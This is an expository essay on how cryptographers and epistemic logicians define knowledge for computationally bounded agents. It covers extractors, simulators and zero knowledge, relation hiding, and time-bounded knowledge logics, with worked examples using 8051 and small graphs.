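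The difference is even clearer for easy problems. One example is the relation between a number and any of its prime factors below 90. An extractor can ignore the prover and try all 24 primes below 90, so a verifier who accepts everyone meets both conditions of the definition with a knowledge error of zero. A prover who holds 8051 and has never tried to divide it then counts as knowing the factor 83. Under the possible-worlds definition, he knows the factors of any number he holds, however large. Under the extractor definition, he knows only those that are feasible to find, but he still counts as knowing them even if he hasn't computed them.

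The cryptographer can reply that security depends on what people could do. Suppose Bob logs in as Alice without her help noticeably more often than the knowledge error allows. Then running the extractor on Bob yields a square root of X in a feasible time. But finding such a root without Alice's secret is as hard as factoring N, so if factoring is infeasible, Bob can't log in that often. This argument doesn't depend on Bob having a square root in his memory. An impostor who could calculate the secret in a minute is as dangerous as one who has already done so. Pass sums up the cryptographic approach in the principle that a player "knows only what he can feasibly compute". This principle sets the upper limit on knowledge that security proofs need.

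Some provers still seem to know too little to count as knowing. Feige and colleagues claim that their single extractor separates "obvious" knowledge from "accidental" knowledge, because it can't rely on a clever analysis of one particular machine. The machine with the table meets this test, since the extractor needs only two of its answers and a little arithmetic, but so does the prover who has never divided 8051. Pass sets a stricter limit with what he calls a *precise* proof of knowledge, which ties the extractor's time to the time the prover actually spent.

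Whether the reply is good enough depends on what we want the word "know" for. A verifier deciding whom to let in can treat the machine with the table as if it had the secret written down, but an engineer whose program has to use the secret can't, because the program can't use the number 7 until it contains instructions for computing it.

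## Zero knowledge written as a formula of epistemic logic

An extractor concerns what the prover knows, but a *zero-knowledge* proof must also ensure that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Cryptographers make this precise without defining what the verifier knows. They require a *simulator*, an efficient procedure that reproduces what the verifier sees without talking to the prover. The reasoning, as Xiao (2009) explains in *On basing ZK ≠ BPP on the hardness of PAC learning*, is that a party learns nothing if it can produce by itself a transcript indistinguishable from the one it gets by interacting with others.

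A logician would rather express zero knowledge as a formula meaning that whatever the verifier knows at the end, he already knew at the start. Such a formula fails if "knows" means possible-worlds knowledge, K. *An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge* (Halpern, Pass and Raman, 2009) instead uses a computational notion of knowledge and gives a formula that holds exactly when a protocol is zero-knowledge.

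### Guessing the verifier's question

The usual example is a protocol about two graphs that are isomorphic, so that some relabelling of the points of one turns it into the other. Let G₀ be the chain 1–2–3–4 and G₁ the chain 2–4–1–3. The prover knows a relabelling f from G₀ to G₁, which sends 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 3 to 1 and 4 to 3. Anyone can find it here by trying all 24 relabellings, but for large graphs nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always works. Wang (2020), in *Zero-Knowledge and An Epistemic Characterization of it*, sets out each round of the protocol as follows:

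1. The prover picks a random relabelling h, applies it to G₁ and sends the resulting graph H. If h swaps 2 and 3, H is the chain 3–4–1–2.
2. The verifier picks b = 0 or b = 1 at random and asks for a relabelling from G_b to H.
3. If b = 1, the prover sends h. If b = 0, he sends the combination of f and then h, which takes 1 to 3, 2 to 4, 3 to 1 and 4 to 2.
4. The verifier checks that the relabelling turns G_b into H.

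If the two graphs were not isomorphic, H could be isomorphic to at most one of them, so a cheating prover would fail each round with probability at least 1/2. His chance of passing all n rounds would be at most 1 in 2ⁿ. This makes the protocol an *interactive proof* for the set L of true statements, here the pairs of isomorphic graphs. In an interactive proof, the verifier runs in expected polynomial time. The honest prover convinces him of any statement in L with a probability that differs negligibly from 1, and no prover, however powerful, convinces him of a statement outside L with more than negligible probability.

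The simulator has the two graphs but not f. It guesses that the verifier will ask question b′, picks a random relabelling σ and computes H by applying σ to G_b′. Then it gives H to the verifier's program and reads off the actual question b. If b = b′, the simulator answers with σ and the round is complete. Otherwise it rewinds the verifier's program and tries again.

A dishonest verifier gains nothing by choosing b based on H, for example by asking for G₀ whenever H joins the points 1 and 2. Since the graphs are isomorphic, a random relabelling of G₀ has exactly the same distribution as a random relabelling of G₁, so H doesn't depend on the simulator's guess. The guess is therefore right half the time, and a round takes two attempts on average. For n rounds the simulator needs about 2n attempts, because it rewinds only the current round. If it had to guess all n questions in advance, it would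 need about 2ⁿ attempts.

In the general definition, for every expected polynomial-time verifier V* there must be an expected polynomial-time simulator whose output, for every statement x in L, is *indistinguishable* from what V* sees. Two families of random strings are indistinguishable if, for every expected polynomial-time test and every constant c, the test's probabilities of accepting a string from each family differ by at most |x|⁻ᶜ once x is long enough. Later versions also give V* and the simulator any information the verifier had beforehand.

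This definition is *computational* zero knowledge. The graph protocol meets a stricter one, *perfect* zero knowledge, because the simulator's output has exactly the right distribution. The weaker definition covers far more statements. According to *Some Facets of Complexity Theory and Cryptography*, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that every problem in NP has a computational zero-knowledge protocol if secure *bit commitments* exist. A bit commitment lets the prover fix a hidden value now and reveal it later.

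An extractor rewinds the prover, while a simulator rewinds the verifier until he sends the challenge it has prepared for. The simulator guesses the challenge in advance, as the impostor did in Schnorr's protocol. With eleven possible challenges, it needs eleven attempts on average, whatever rule the verifier uses. With 2²⁵⁶ challenges, rewinding until the guess is right is infeasible, but preparing for a challenge in advance still works for an honest verifier, who picks his challenge without regard to the commitment.

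A simulated transcript contains correct answers from a "prover" who knows nothing. So a transcript of a real conversation is no evidence to a third party, who can't tell whether the verifier made it up. The verifier has better evidence, since he knows he chose b after receiving H.

### What goes wrong with possible worlds

We could try to define zero knowledge with K by requiring that the verifier know nothing at the end that he did not know at the start, apart from the statement itself.

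For the graphs, this misses the leaks that matter. The verifier already knows, in the sense of K, that f turns G₀ into G₁, just as Bob already knew the factors that Alice sent him. A careless prover who sent f would therefore teach the verifier nothing in this sense. The verifier also already knows that the graphs are isomorphic, so he does not even learn from the protocol what it is supposed to prove.

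It also counts harmless things as leaks. The verifier learns which graph H the prover sent, which he could not have known beforehand. But he could have made such a graph himself, just as Bob could have tossed the coins whose results Alice sent him.

K gives an even worse result for the protocol behind the NP result, in which the prover shows that he can colour a graph with three colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. In each round the prover shuffles the three colours, puts the colour of every point in its own locked box and sends all the boxes. The verifier picks an edge, the prover opens the two boxes at its ends, and the verifier checks that the colours differ. To stop even a very powerful cheating prover from changing the colours after sending the boxes, each box must determine its content. The full set of boxes then determines which points share a colour, so under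 K the verifier knows the prover's solution as soon as the boxes arrive. The protocol is zero-knowledge only because opening a box without the prover's help is infeasible.

### Knowing a value

Fischer and Zuck (1987) tried to repair the logic for such protocols in *Relative Knowledge and Belief*, a Yale technical report. One of their objections to K is that epistemic logic deals with knowledge of propositions, whereas a prover may want to show that he knows a value. In Alice's login, that value can be any square root of the number. The square roots of 49 modulo 8051, for example, include 7 and 90.

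Breaking the value into propositions about its binary digits doesn't work, because the digits can come from different roots. In seven digits, 7 is 0000111 and 90 is 1011010. Someone could know that some root begins with 1011 and that some root ends with 111, and combine these into 1011111, or 95, whose square leaves the remainder 974, not 49. Fischer and Zuck therefore define knowledge of a *multi-valued function*, which assigns a set of acceptable values to each state. An agent knows such a function, in the sense of K, if some single value is acceptable in every state he cannot distinguish from the actual one.

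This is still too generous, since anyone who holds 49 and 8051 then knows a square root. Requiring an efficient method for finding roots would be too strict, because finding them is as hard as factoring and Alice has no such method either. She knows the root of her number because she began with the root and squared it. Fischer and Zuck call this *accidental* knowledge. Yoram Moses proposed in 1987 that an agent's knowledge is feasible if an efficient algorithm can decide, from the agent's local state, whether K holds. Fischer and Zuck find this too restrictive for the same reason, since such an algorithm has to agree with K everywhere.

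They define an agent's knowledge relative to a program M, called a *knowledge generator*. M runs in probabilistic polynomial time on the agent's local state and must return either an acceptable value or "?" in every state of the system. The agent knows the value relative to M in a state if M returns something other than "?" there. For Alice, M can square the number on her secret tape and return the secret number if its square matches her public one. For Bob, whose tape contains nothing useful, the same M returns "?". This definition is close to algorithmic knowledge with a sound algorithm, which Halpern, Moses and Vardi defined seven years later, except that M returns a value where their algorithm answers "Yes".

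Fischer and Zuck applied this to a protocol for square roots. Suppose the secret is 90 and the public number is its square modulo 8051, which is 49. The prover picks a random number, say 10, and sends its square, 100. The verifier sends b = 0 or b = 1. The prover returns 10 if b = 0 and 10 × 90 = 900 if b = 1. The verifier squares the reply and compares it, modulo 8051, with 100 if b = 0 or with 100 × 49 = 4900 if b = 1. The reply 900 passes because 900² = 810,000 leaves the remainder 4900. Anyone who has both replies can divide 900 by 10 to get the secret.

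For any prover program Q, honest or not, the prover's local state after t accepted rounds contains his coin tosses and all the verifier's questions, which is enough to replay the conversation. For each round in turn, the knowledge generator for Q changes only that round's question and reruns Q up to that point with the same coin tosses. If the new reply also passes the check, the generator divides one reply by the other and returns a square root. If no round works, it returns "?". The generator can fail after an accepted conversation only if the verifier's sequence of questions was the only one of the 2ᵗ possible that Q could answer with those coin tosses. So the verifier accepts while the generator fails in at most one run in 2ᵗ.

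From this they derive what an accepting verifier may believe. With confidence 1 − δ, he believes that the prover can compute a square root with probability at least 1 − ε, where

δ = 1/(2ᵗ ε)

With 20 rounds, for example, both ε and δ can be about 1 in 1,000. If the verifier makes ε smaller, δ grows by the same factor. The result holds separately for each program Q, because there is no probability distribution over the programs that a cheating prover might choose. The generator depends on Q, but the verifier's reasoning is the same for all provers.

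This logic can express what the prover knows and what the verifier learns about it, but not what the verifier fails to learn. Fischer and Zuck left that to future work and explained why it is difficult. Even if someone shows that the verifier gains no knowledge that the logic can express, the verifier may still have gained something important that the logic cannot express. To rule this out, one would have to prove that every protocol that is zero-knowledge according to the logic also has a simulator, as the original definition requires.

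### From practical knowledge to relation hiding

*A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Zero Knowledge* (Halpern, Moses and Tuttle, May 1988) introduced *practical knowledge*, a notion of knowledge for agents who are limited to probabilistic polynomial time and may make rare errors. The paper used this notion to define interactive proofs and proved that in a zero-knowledge proof the verifier gains no practical knowledge of any fact other than the one being proved. It also extended this result to knowledge of how to compute something, such as the factors of a number.

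Their theorem derives a statement about knowledge from the existence of simulators. They left open whether some formula of epistemic logic holds if and only if the proof is zero-knowledge, which is the requirement Fischer and Zuck had described. Halpern, Pass and Raman found such a formula twenty-one years later.

Their formula is about runs of a protocol, in which an agent's local state contains the time, his initial information, the messages he has received and the coin tosses he has used. As Wang presents the definitions, they work with the system P × V^pp, which contains all the runs in which the honest prover P interacts with any probabilistic polynomial-time verifier V*, so the formula also covers dishonest verifiers.

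Facts about the initial situation take the form of a relation R(s, t, y), where s is the prover's initial state, t is the verifier's initial state and y is a witness string. A polynomial-time algorithm can check R. For the graphs, R could be "y is a relabelling from G₀ to G₁". Knowing such a fact means being able to generate a y for which R(s, t, y) holds.

Let M be a function that assigns a decoding algorithm M(V*) to each verifier program V*. The algorithm takes the verifier's local state and some extra random bits, and returns a string. The operator at the centre of the theorem is

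Gᵥ(M, m, λ) R

which is true if the verifier knows that, at time m, M generates a witness for R with probability at least λ. Despite the computation inside it, this is still a statement of epistemic logic, since "knows" here refers to all the points where the verifier has the same local state.

A system is *relation hiding* for L if, for every polynomial-time relation R and every M whose algorithms run in expected polynomial time, there are a function M′ of the same kind and a negligible error ε such that, for every probability λ and every time m, this formula is true at time 0 of every run:

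(the prover's initial state contains a witness for x ∧ Gᵥ(M, m, λ) R) ⇒ Gᵥ(M′, 0, λ − ε) R

In words, if the verifier can generate a witness for R during the conversation, he could have generated one with almost the same probability before it began. The condition about the prover's state restricts the formula to true statements, so learning that x is true doesn't count against the protocol.

If the prover sends f outright, the definition counts this as a leak unless relabellings are easy to find. M can be the program that copies the last message, so Gᵥ(M, 1, 1) R holds for the relation "y is a relabelling from G₀ to G₁", but no M′ is known that finds f from the two graphs alone. Unless one exists, this protocol is not relation hiding. In the proper protocol, the verifier ends up with a graph H and a relabelling that produces it from G₀ or G₁. This is a witness for another relation, but it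 isn't a leak, because he could have produced one before the conversation by shuffling the labels of G₀. Learning which H the prover sent isn't a leak either, because R may refer only to the initial states.

The constant algorithms that were a problem for algorithmic knowledge cause few problems here, because each M′(V*) must work on statements of every length and a program can contain only finitely many built-in answers. The drawback is that the definition implies nothing about any one pair of graphs.

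The theorem is that an interactive proof (P, V) for L is computational zero knowledge if and only if the system P × V^pp is relation hiding for L.

One direction turns a simulator into M′. Suppose that after the conversation the verifier can generate a witness for R with probability 0.6. Before the conversation, he can run the simulator and apply the same decoding algorithm to the simulated record. If this produced a witness with probability only 0.5, then decoding a record and checking the witness would be an efficient test that accepts real records 60 per cent of the time and simulated ones 50 per cent of the time, so the simulator's output would be distinguishable from a real record. The argument needs R to be efficiently checkable. If R refers to the prover's secret, the test must also have access to that secret.

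The proof of the other direction must construct a simulator from a statement about witnesses, and it does so by treating a convincing record of the conversation as a witness. For a single test D, let R be the relation "D accepts y". After the conversation, the verifier can generate a y that D accepts as often as it accepts real records, by handing over his own record. Relation hiding then gives an M′ that, before the conversation, generates a y that D accepts at least nearly as often. A simulator must work for every test at once, and no test may accept its output noticeably more or less often than real records. The full proof therefore needs a more carefully chosen relation, which Halpern, Pass and Raman construct from the verifier's program V*. The algorithm that generates witnesses for this relation at time 0 is the simulator.

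I find the second direction of the theorem more informative because it shows that requiring a simulator is no stricter than requiring that the verifier learn nothing. If a protocol has no simulator, then after running it a verifier can do some specific, efficiently checkable task about the initial situation that it could not do before.

The formula saves little work, however, because showing that a protocol is relation hiding normally means building the simulator first. Pucella observes in his 2013 survey that epistemic logic has had several successes in defining security properties and somewhat fewer in verifying them. Jaramillo (2021), in *Epistemic Logics for Cryptographic Protocols and Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, makes a similar point about the papers of 1988 and 2009, which characterise the requirements of zero knowledge without focusing on how to specify a protocol. Jaramillo instead proposes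 a logic with explicit actions and probabilities, in which one models each step of the three-colouring protocol and its rewound simulation, then checks whether the requirements hold.

### The extractor as a knowledge algorithm

Halpern, Pass and Raman also state that variants of their formula characterise concurrent zero knowledge, where the verifier may hold many overlapping conversations, and proofs of knowledge, as defined by Feige, Fiat and Shamir and by Tompa and Woll.

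The definitions make it clear why proofs of knowledge fit. The operator has a counterpart for the prover, Gₚ(M, m, λ) R, which is true if the prover knows that at time m he can use M to generate a witness for R with probability at least λ. Let R be the witness relation of the protocol, and suppose that a prover convinces the verifier with probability λ. Tompa and Woll require that the verifier accepts while the extractor fails with probability at most ε. The extractor must then succeed with probability at least λ − ε. If we write M for the function that assigns to each prover program the extractor working on that program, this becomes

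Gₚ(M, 0, λ − ε) R

So the formula for a proof of knowledge should be an implication from "the verifier will accept with probability at least λ" to this. The same reasoning explains the time limit in Bellare and Goldreich's definition. A prover who repeats the extraction until he finds a witness needs 1/(λ − ε) attempts on average, and he can check each candidate to know when to stop.

Algorithmic knowledge, X, depends on the agent's own algorithm and data. An extractor similarly needs the prover's program and data, both of which are in the prover's local state. The extractor outputs a string w, but a simple algorithm can use it to answer the question "Does x have a witness?" The algorithm runs the extractor for a fixed polynomial time, checks whether the pair (x, w) belongs to the witness relation, and answers "Yes" if so and "?" otherwise. It never answers "No", and the check ensures that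 "Yes" is always right, so the algorithm is sound whatever program the prover runs.

The conversion loses information, since everybody may already know that x has a witness, as they do for Alice's public number. A better approach keeps the string and treats the extractor as Fischer and Zuck's knowledge generator, which returns an acceptable value or "?". Their generator for the square-root protocol is an extractor that rewinds the prover and divides one reply by the other.

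So an extractor is a sound knowledge algorithm that outputs a witness. X depends on the algorithm the agent has, while the extractor-based definition depends on one the agent could apply to itself. The machine that answered Schnorr's challenges from a table would output 7 if we replaced its algorithm with the extractor and left the table unchanged. It therefore already had all the information it needed, and lacked only what Halpern, Moses and Vardi call operational knowledge.

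"Could apply" can also be read in two ways. Bellare and Goldreich require one extractor for all provers, so an agent would need only a single general program. In relation hiding and in Fischer and Zuck's theorem, M is a function that assigns an algorithm to each program. Fischer and Zuck describe how to build theirs from Q, but the general definition requires only that a suitable algorithm exists for each program, even if nobody can find it.

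### When no simulator exists but nobody can prove it

A 2025 result challenges this use of existence. It concerns single-message proofs, like ordinary mathematical proofs, with *perfect soundness*, meaning that no message would convince the verifier of a false statement. Goldreich and Oren showed in 1994 that such proofs can't be zero-knowledge for hard statements.

Relation hiding gives a short explanation. Let R be the relation "y is a message that the verifier would accept for x". After receiving the message, the verifier can generate such a y by copying it. If the protocol were relation hiding, he could have generated one beforehand from x alone, with probability close to 1 whenever x is true. No such message exists when x is false, so he could determine whether x is true without the prover by trying to generate a message and checking it. So for statements whose truth is hard to determine,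 the protocol has no simulator, and the verifier gains the ability to convince other people of x.

Rahul Ilango, in *Gödel in Cryptography* (2025), gets around this by weakening the definition. His protocol has no simulator, but a strong logical system, fixed in advance, cannot prove that there is none. In outline, the prover's message shows that either x is true or a certain unrelated logical formula has a counterexample, without revealing which. The formula has no counterexample, so the verifier can rely on x, but the logical system has no feasibly short proof that the formula lacks one. If there were a counterexample, a simulator could use it to produce acceptable messages without knowing anything about x. The construction depends on unproved assumptions, among them Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák's 1989 conjecture that no proof system has the shortest proofs, up to a polynomial factor,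 for all logical truths.

Ilango calls such proofs *effectively* zero-knowledge. He shows that they have every security property of ordinary zero knowledge that one can express as a game between an attacker and an efficient referee. These include most of the properties that applications need.

By the 2009 theorem, the verifier in this protocol gains knowledge, since his new ability to produce the message is a counterexample to relation hiding. But this knowledge gives an attacker no advantage in those games. The existence of a simulator is therefore sufficient for security in such applications, but not necessary.

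Changing the notion of knowledge inside the epistemic formula can't make it express effective zero knowledge. The existence of a suitable M′ depends only on the set of runs and on which algorithms there are, but whether someone can refute its existence also depends on a choice of axioms, which neither the runs nor the agents' local states contain. To express effective zero knowledge, a logician would have to add a logical system to the model and specify which proofs in it are short enough to count.

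## How much computation may count as knowing

Extractors, simulators and knowledge algorithms all need a time limit, and the limit largely determines how much an agent knows. Halpern, Moses and Vardi require an agent's algorithm to finish within one round of the run, but the modeller decides how long a round lasts. Suppose a receiver's only method is trial division. If a round has room for 2^1024 divisions, he has algorithmic knowledge of the factors of any 2,048-bit product, so he is again omniscient about factoring. If a round is too short for a single division, he doesn't know that 83 divides 8051 even when someone suggests trying 83. Cryptographers limit their extractors to polynomial time, which rules out trial division on long numbers but allows an exponent of 2 or 50.

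### Knowledge within a stated time

A logic can avoid fixing a single limit on computation by including the limit in every statement about knowledge. Duc's *On the Epistemic Foundations of Agent Theories* replaces the single operator K with a series of operators. The formula Kˣφ means that if someone asks the agent about φ, he can reliably arrive at the answer "yes" within x units of time. "Reliably" means that he can pick the right procedure himself, so it isn't enough that one of his procedures happens to work. He may prove φ, look the answer up or ask an expert. Kˣφ doesn't mean that he will know φ in x units of time, because he has no reason to work on a question that nobody asks.

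Suppose the receiver tests 8051 by dividing it by each prime in order, each division counts as one unit, and φ is "8051 has a prime factor below 90". He finds the factor 83 at the twenty-third division, so K²³φ is true and K²²φ is false. Duc defines explicit knowledge as K⁰φ, what the agent can answer at once, and implicit knowledge as ∃x Kˣφ, what he can answer eventually.

Under possible-worlds knowledge, whoever knows φ and "φ implies ψ" also knows ψ. In Duc's logic this fails for explicit knowledge. An agent may have K⁰φ and K⁰(φ ⇒ ψ) but not K⁰ψ, and he may even know nothing explicitly. The principle survives in a weaker form:

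(∃x Kˣφ ∧ ∃y Kʸ(φ ⇒ ψ)) ⇒ ∃z Kᶻψ

Two other principles complete the basic logic. The agent can eventually establish every theorem, and if he can answer within x units, he can also answer within any larger number. Duc's agents are therefore rational, unlike those in the logics of explicit knowledge, who may be unable to draw even elementary inferences. But they are rational only eventually, because the formula doesn't determine z and even a z of 2^1024 satisfies it.

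Duc uses complexity theory to get actual numbers. Suppose an agent explicitly knows some sentences of propositional logic with total length m, and someone asks him about a consequence of length l. He can check a truth table with at most 2ˡ rows, each taking time P(m), which is polynomial in m. If c measures his speed, he can answer within t = c × P(m) × 2ˡ units, and Kᵗφ becomes a law for such questions. The 2ˡ limit holds only if the question mentions every basic sentence in his premises. Otherwise the table needs more rows. Another agent can use the same estimate to predict how soon he will answer, without working out the answer herself.

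Predicting what an agent will not know is harder. Duc's example is public-key encryption, where a sender wants to be sure that nobody without the key can read the message within a reasonable time. That requires a lower bound on the time decryption takes without the key, and nobody has proved a useful one for factoring.

Duc left it open whether a program can decide which formulas are theorems of the basic logic. In *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, Artemov and Kuznets (2014) credit Duc with the idea of using complexity theory. But they object that the later version in Duc's doctoral thesis has no convenient semantics and relies on cost functions that Duc never specifies.

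### How long a claim to knowledge has to be

Artemov and Kuznets test the logic instead of setting a limit for the agent. They object that awareness sets, impossible worlds and the other repairs merely switch knowledge on or off. None of these explains why many adults can work out a strategy that never loses at noughts and crosses, but nobody has done so for chess.

One approach is to identify the agent with a proof system and compare the length of a true claim that the agent knows F with the length of a proof of F. A logic passes the *weak test* if, for every such claim, F has a proof whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the claim. It passes the *strong test* if a polynomial-time algorithm can construct the proof from the claim. The comparison uses the claim's length rather than F's because stating a theorem doesn't help anyone prove it. Fermat's last theorem is short to state,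 but mathematicians took centuries to prove it. The computer-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, by contrast, gives a machine enough information to verify the theorem again.

Ordinary epistemic logics fail both tests if, as most complexity theorists believe, NP differs from co-NP. In these logics, agents know every logical truth, and the claim that F is known is only one symbol longer than F, because it consists of F with the knowledge operator □ in front. If such a logic passed the weak test, every logical truth would therefore have a proof at most polynomially longer than itself. NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs, would then equal co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Passing the strong test would also give P = NP, so finding short proofs would be as feasible as checking them.

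This argument holds for any method of proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Restricting agents' automatic knowledge to the axioms doesn't help, since they can still derive all the other logical truths with longer proofs. An earlier logic of Duc's, with an operator meaning "after some effort", fails because the amount of effort is unspecified.

A logic can pass if its claims contain more information. The sentence p ⇒ p serves as an example. It follows from two common axiom schemes:

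- k: φ ⇒ (ψ ⇒ φ)
- s: (φ ⇒ (ψ ⇒ χ)) ⇒ ((φ ⇒ ψ) ⇒ (φ ⇒ χ))

The proof has five lines: an instance of s, an instance of k, their combination, another instance of k, and a second combination.

| What the claim records | Claim to know p ⇒ p | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the proof | □(p ⇒ p) | Fails both tests, if NP and co-NP differ |
| Number of steps | □₅(p ⇒ p) | Passes the weak test if one measures a proof by its number of lines |
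| Arrangement of the steps | [(•·•)·•](p ⇒ p) | Passes the weak test even if one counts every symbol |
| Arrangement and axioms | [(s·k)·k](p ⇒ p) | Passes the strong test |

In the second row, Artemov and Kuznets count the number 5 as five symbols. If they counted its digits instead, a claim to know something "in 10³⁰⁰ steps" would be short even though the proof was long. In the third row, each dot stands for an axiom, and one still has to guess which axiom. The last row names the axioms, so a program can rebuild the proof. The system in that row is a fragment of *justification logic*, in which a claim to know something includes the reason for it.

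The test therefore puts no limit on what an agent knows. An agent may know a theorem whose proof takes 10³⁰⁰ steps, provided the claim is equally long. The test also doesn't capture the receiver's problem, which is that he can't find the factors. The claim "The receiver knows that 83 × 97 = 8051" already contains them, so anyone can prove the equation with one multiplication. Artemov and Kuznets cover only claims without assumptions, and leave knowledge based on other information to future work.

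### Knowing as having an efficient method

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, starts from the questions an agent can answer. The largest known prime at the time was 2^43,112,609 − 1. A program that tests each larger number in turn will find the next prime before reaching twice that size. The phrase "the first prime larger than 2^43,112,609 − 1" therefore describes exactly one number, but nobody would say that we know this prime.

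The best explanation Aaronson can suggest is a difference in methods. We have an algorithm that outputs the digits of 2ᵏ − 1 in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits, but no similarly efficient algorithm that provably finds the next prime after it. By this standard, the next prime would become known if somebody proved a certain conjecture about the gaps between primes.

Aaronson also applies the idea to everyday knowledge. Someone who knows Spanish, or the rules of bridge, has an internal algorithm for answering a very large set of questions in a reasonable time. He argues that this "knowing how" is more basic than knowing particular truths. This view explains an example of Robert Stalnaker's, in which a person can readily confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but can't readily say what the prime factors of 1591 are. The two answers have the same content, but the questions belong to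 different infinite families, multiplication and factoring, and the person has a fast method only for the first.

He then worries that omniscience could return in the form of abilities. If an agent can efficiently compute both f and g, it seems she can also efficiently compute their sum or their composition. If we add every ability that can be built this way, we might end up with an agent who can efficiently compute anything.

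Aaronson uses a 1965 result by Alan Cobham to show that combining efficient abilities doesn't produce an inefficient one. Cobham's list of efficient functions starts with constants, addition, multiplication, some operations on binary digits and a function that turns an n-bit number into one of about n² bits. One can extend the list by pairing two results, feeding one function's output into another, or repeating a function a limited number of times if it never lengthens its input. The functions built this way are exactly those that a machine can compute in polynomial time. So if factoring takes longer than polynomial time, no combination of efficient abilities under these rules is enough to factor.

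The closure holds because polynomial time has no fixed exponent. If two methods each take n² steps on an input of n digits, and the first outputs n² digits, running the second on that output takes n⁴ steps, which would exceed a fixed budget of n². Chaining ten such methods takes n^1024 steps, which is still polynomial.

Aaronson lists three objections to his own proposal:

- An agent who has every efficient ability can't learn a new algorithm. He replies that she may have an ability without knowing that she has it, and admits that this calls for a further account of knowledge about algorithms.
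- A single question belongs to many families. "Is 432,150 composite?" is an instance of a hard question about large numbers, and also of a very easy one about large numbers that end in 0. Aaronson thinks what matters is whether the agent has a fast method for some such family and recognises that the question belongs to it.
- Chess on a board of 8 × 8 squares takes a fixed number of steps, perhaps 10⁶⁰, and any fixed number counts as polynomial. His reply is that the growth of a problem's cost usually does explain why particular cases are hard, though it need not.

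The last objection also applies to the 2,048-bit product. Cobham's starting list includes every function that is nonzero for only finitely many inputs, so using a table of the factors of all 2,048-bit numbers counts as an efficient ability. Aaronson concludes that complexity theory hasn't come close to solving the problem of omniscience and handles only the limiting case in which the questions grow without bound.

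### What an agent can use in time to act

A limit in seconds seems more natural for a particular person and a particular question. Soysal (2023), in *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge*, proposes that an agent knows φ if she can easily and correctly compute that φ is true, so that she can make her actions depend on whether φ is true.

In Soysal's example, Ola has never thought about the number 19,822 but can say immediately that 19,822 + 2 = 19,824. On Soysal's account, she knew this before anyone asked. Ola also knows that her school has 6,299 students and can use that number to order the right amount of school gear, but she can't say whether it is prime when asked. It is prime, and showing this by trial division takes 22 divisions. Ola does not know that 6,299 is prime, since she can't act on that information.

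In Soysal's model, an agent has a knowledge algorithm like those of Halpern, Moses and Vardi. She believes φ if the algorithm answers "Yes" within a threshold of ε units of time, and she knows φ if the answer is also right. Soysal combines this with impossible worlds. The worlds an agent considers possible are those where every sentence she can easily compute to be true is true, and every sentence she can easily compute not to be true is not true. Learning still means ruling out worlds, as in the original logic. Unlike the model of Halpern, Moses and Vardi, Soysal's also covers knowledge that people don't put into words. For example, a baseball outfielder may know where the ball will land for the purpose of catching it.

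In this model, an agent may not know something that follows by easy steps from what she knows. Suppose the time limit ε is five seconds, and Ola needs three seconds to confirm φ and three to confirm ψ. If someone asks about "φ and ψ", she needs at least six, so she knows each part but not the conjunction. Soysal accepts this result, and represents logical competence by requiring that an agent who would assent to both parts would eventually assent to the conjunction. As with Duc's principles, the laws of reasoning hold eventually but not within the time limit.

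Soysal suggests that "easily" means within a few seconds, but lets the threshold depend on the context in which someone attributes the knowledge, so that it may be a split second in a timed quiz. Stalnaker had already granted that there is no natural place to draw this line and that people may draw it somewhat arbitrarily. This matters little for human beings, because Ola's sum takes a moment and a hard calculation takes hours. Machines vary much more. A processor that does a billion divisions a second can find the smaller factor of any 19-digit product of two primes in under five seconds, so under Soysal's definition with a five-second threshold it knows the factors. A processor a thousand times slower, with the same data and program, does not. Similarly, a language model that may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers has a larger computational budget than one that must answer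 at once.

The threshold limits how long an agent may take, but it doesn't exclude constant algorithms, so someone who immediately answered "Yes" to everything would know every truth. Soysal agrees that knowledge plausibly requires more than being right, and mentions conditions one could add. One is that the algorithm must also be right in nearby possible worlds, but "83 divides 8051" is true in every possible world, so the constant algorithm meets that condition too. Another is that the algorithm must be right about a class of similar propositions, but then someone has to choose the class, as with Aaronson's families of questions.

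### The steps taken in one conversation

Cryptographers already require an extractor to work for a whole class of statements, but their time limits are loose. Pass illustrates this with a prover whose running time depends on the messages he receives. On an input of length n, he takes n steps in 99 per cent of conversations and n⁵⁰ steps in the rest. If n is 10, he usually takes 10 steps but occasionally takes 10⁵⁰.

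A polynomial limit allows an extractor that takes n⁵⁰ steps. Shai Halevi and Silvio Micali proposed *conservative* proofs of knowledge, which tie the extractor's average time to the prover's, but this doesn't help much here because rare long runs raise this prover's average to about 10⁴⁸ steps. At a billion steps per second, that is more than 10³¹ years. So the definition allows us to say that the prover knows a secret after a conversation in which he took ten steps, even if he would need 10⁴⁸ steps to compute it.

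Pass therefore ties the limit to the number of steps the prover takes in the conversation. In a *precise proof of knowledge*, if the prover takes t steps in a conversation that convinces the verifier, he could compute a witness in about 2t steps, or some other constant multiple of t. Unlike earlier definitions, this one captures what it means for a particular prover to know a witness in a particular interaction.

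Under the ordinary definition, a prover who had never divided 8051 counted as knowing its factor 83, because the extractor had time to find it by itself. Pass's definition excludes this case, because a prover who takes a single step leaves the extractor no time to try all 24 primes below 90. The case of the machine that answers Schnorr's challenges from a table is less clear. The extractor needs two of the machine's answers and a division modulo a large number, and the division may take longer than looking up the answers. Whether the machine knows the secret then depends on how large a multiple of the prover's running time t the extractor is allowed.

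Pass changes zero knowledge in the same way. In *precise zero knowledge*, a verifier who takes t steps in a conversation could reconstruct whatever he saw in it alone in about 2t steps. Ordinary simulators can take far longer. In a protocol by Feige and Shamir, the simulator runs the verifier's program n² times with fresh messages. Suppose the verifier takes n steps 99 per cent of the time and n⁵⁰ steps otherwise. For n = 30, the simulator makes 900 runs, and the probability that all of them are short is about 1 in 8,500. The simulator therefore almost always takes at least n⁵⁰ steps, although the verifier takes that many in only 1 per cent of conversations.

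The difference matters to someone who wants to deny having taken part in a conversation. Suppose a gatekeeper obtains a record of the conversation in n steps, but would have needed n⁵⁰ steps to fabricate it with the simulator. The record is then plausible evidence that the conversation took place. With a precise simulator, he could have fabricated the record in not many more than n steps, so it would no longer be such evidence.

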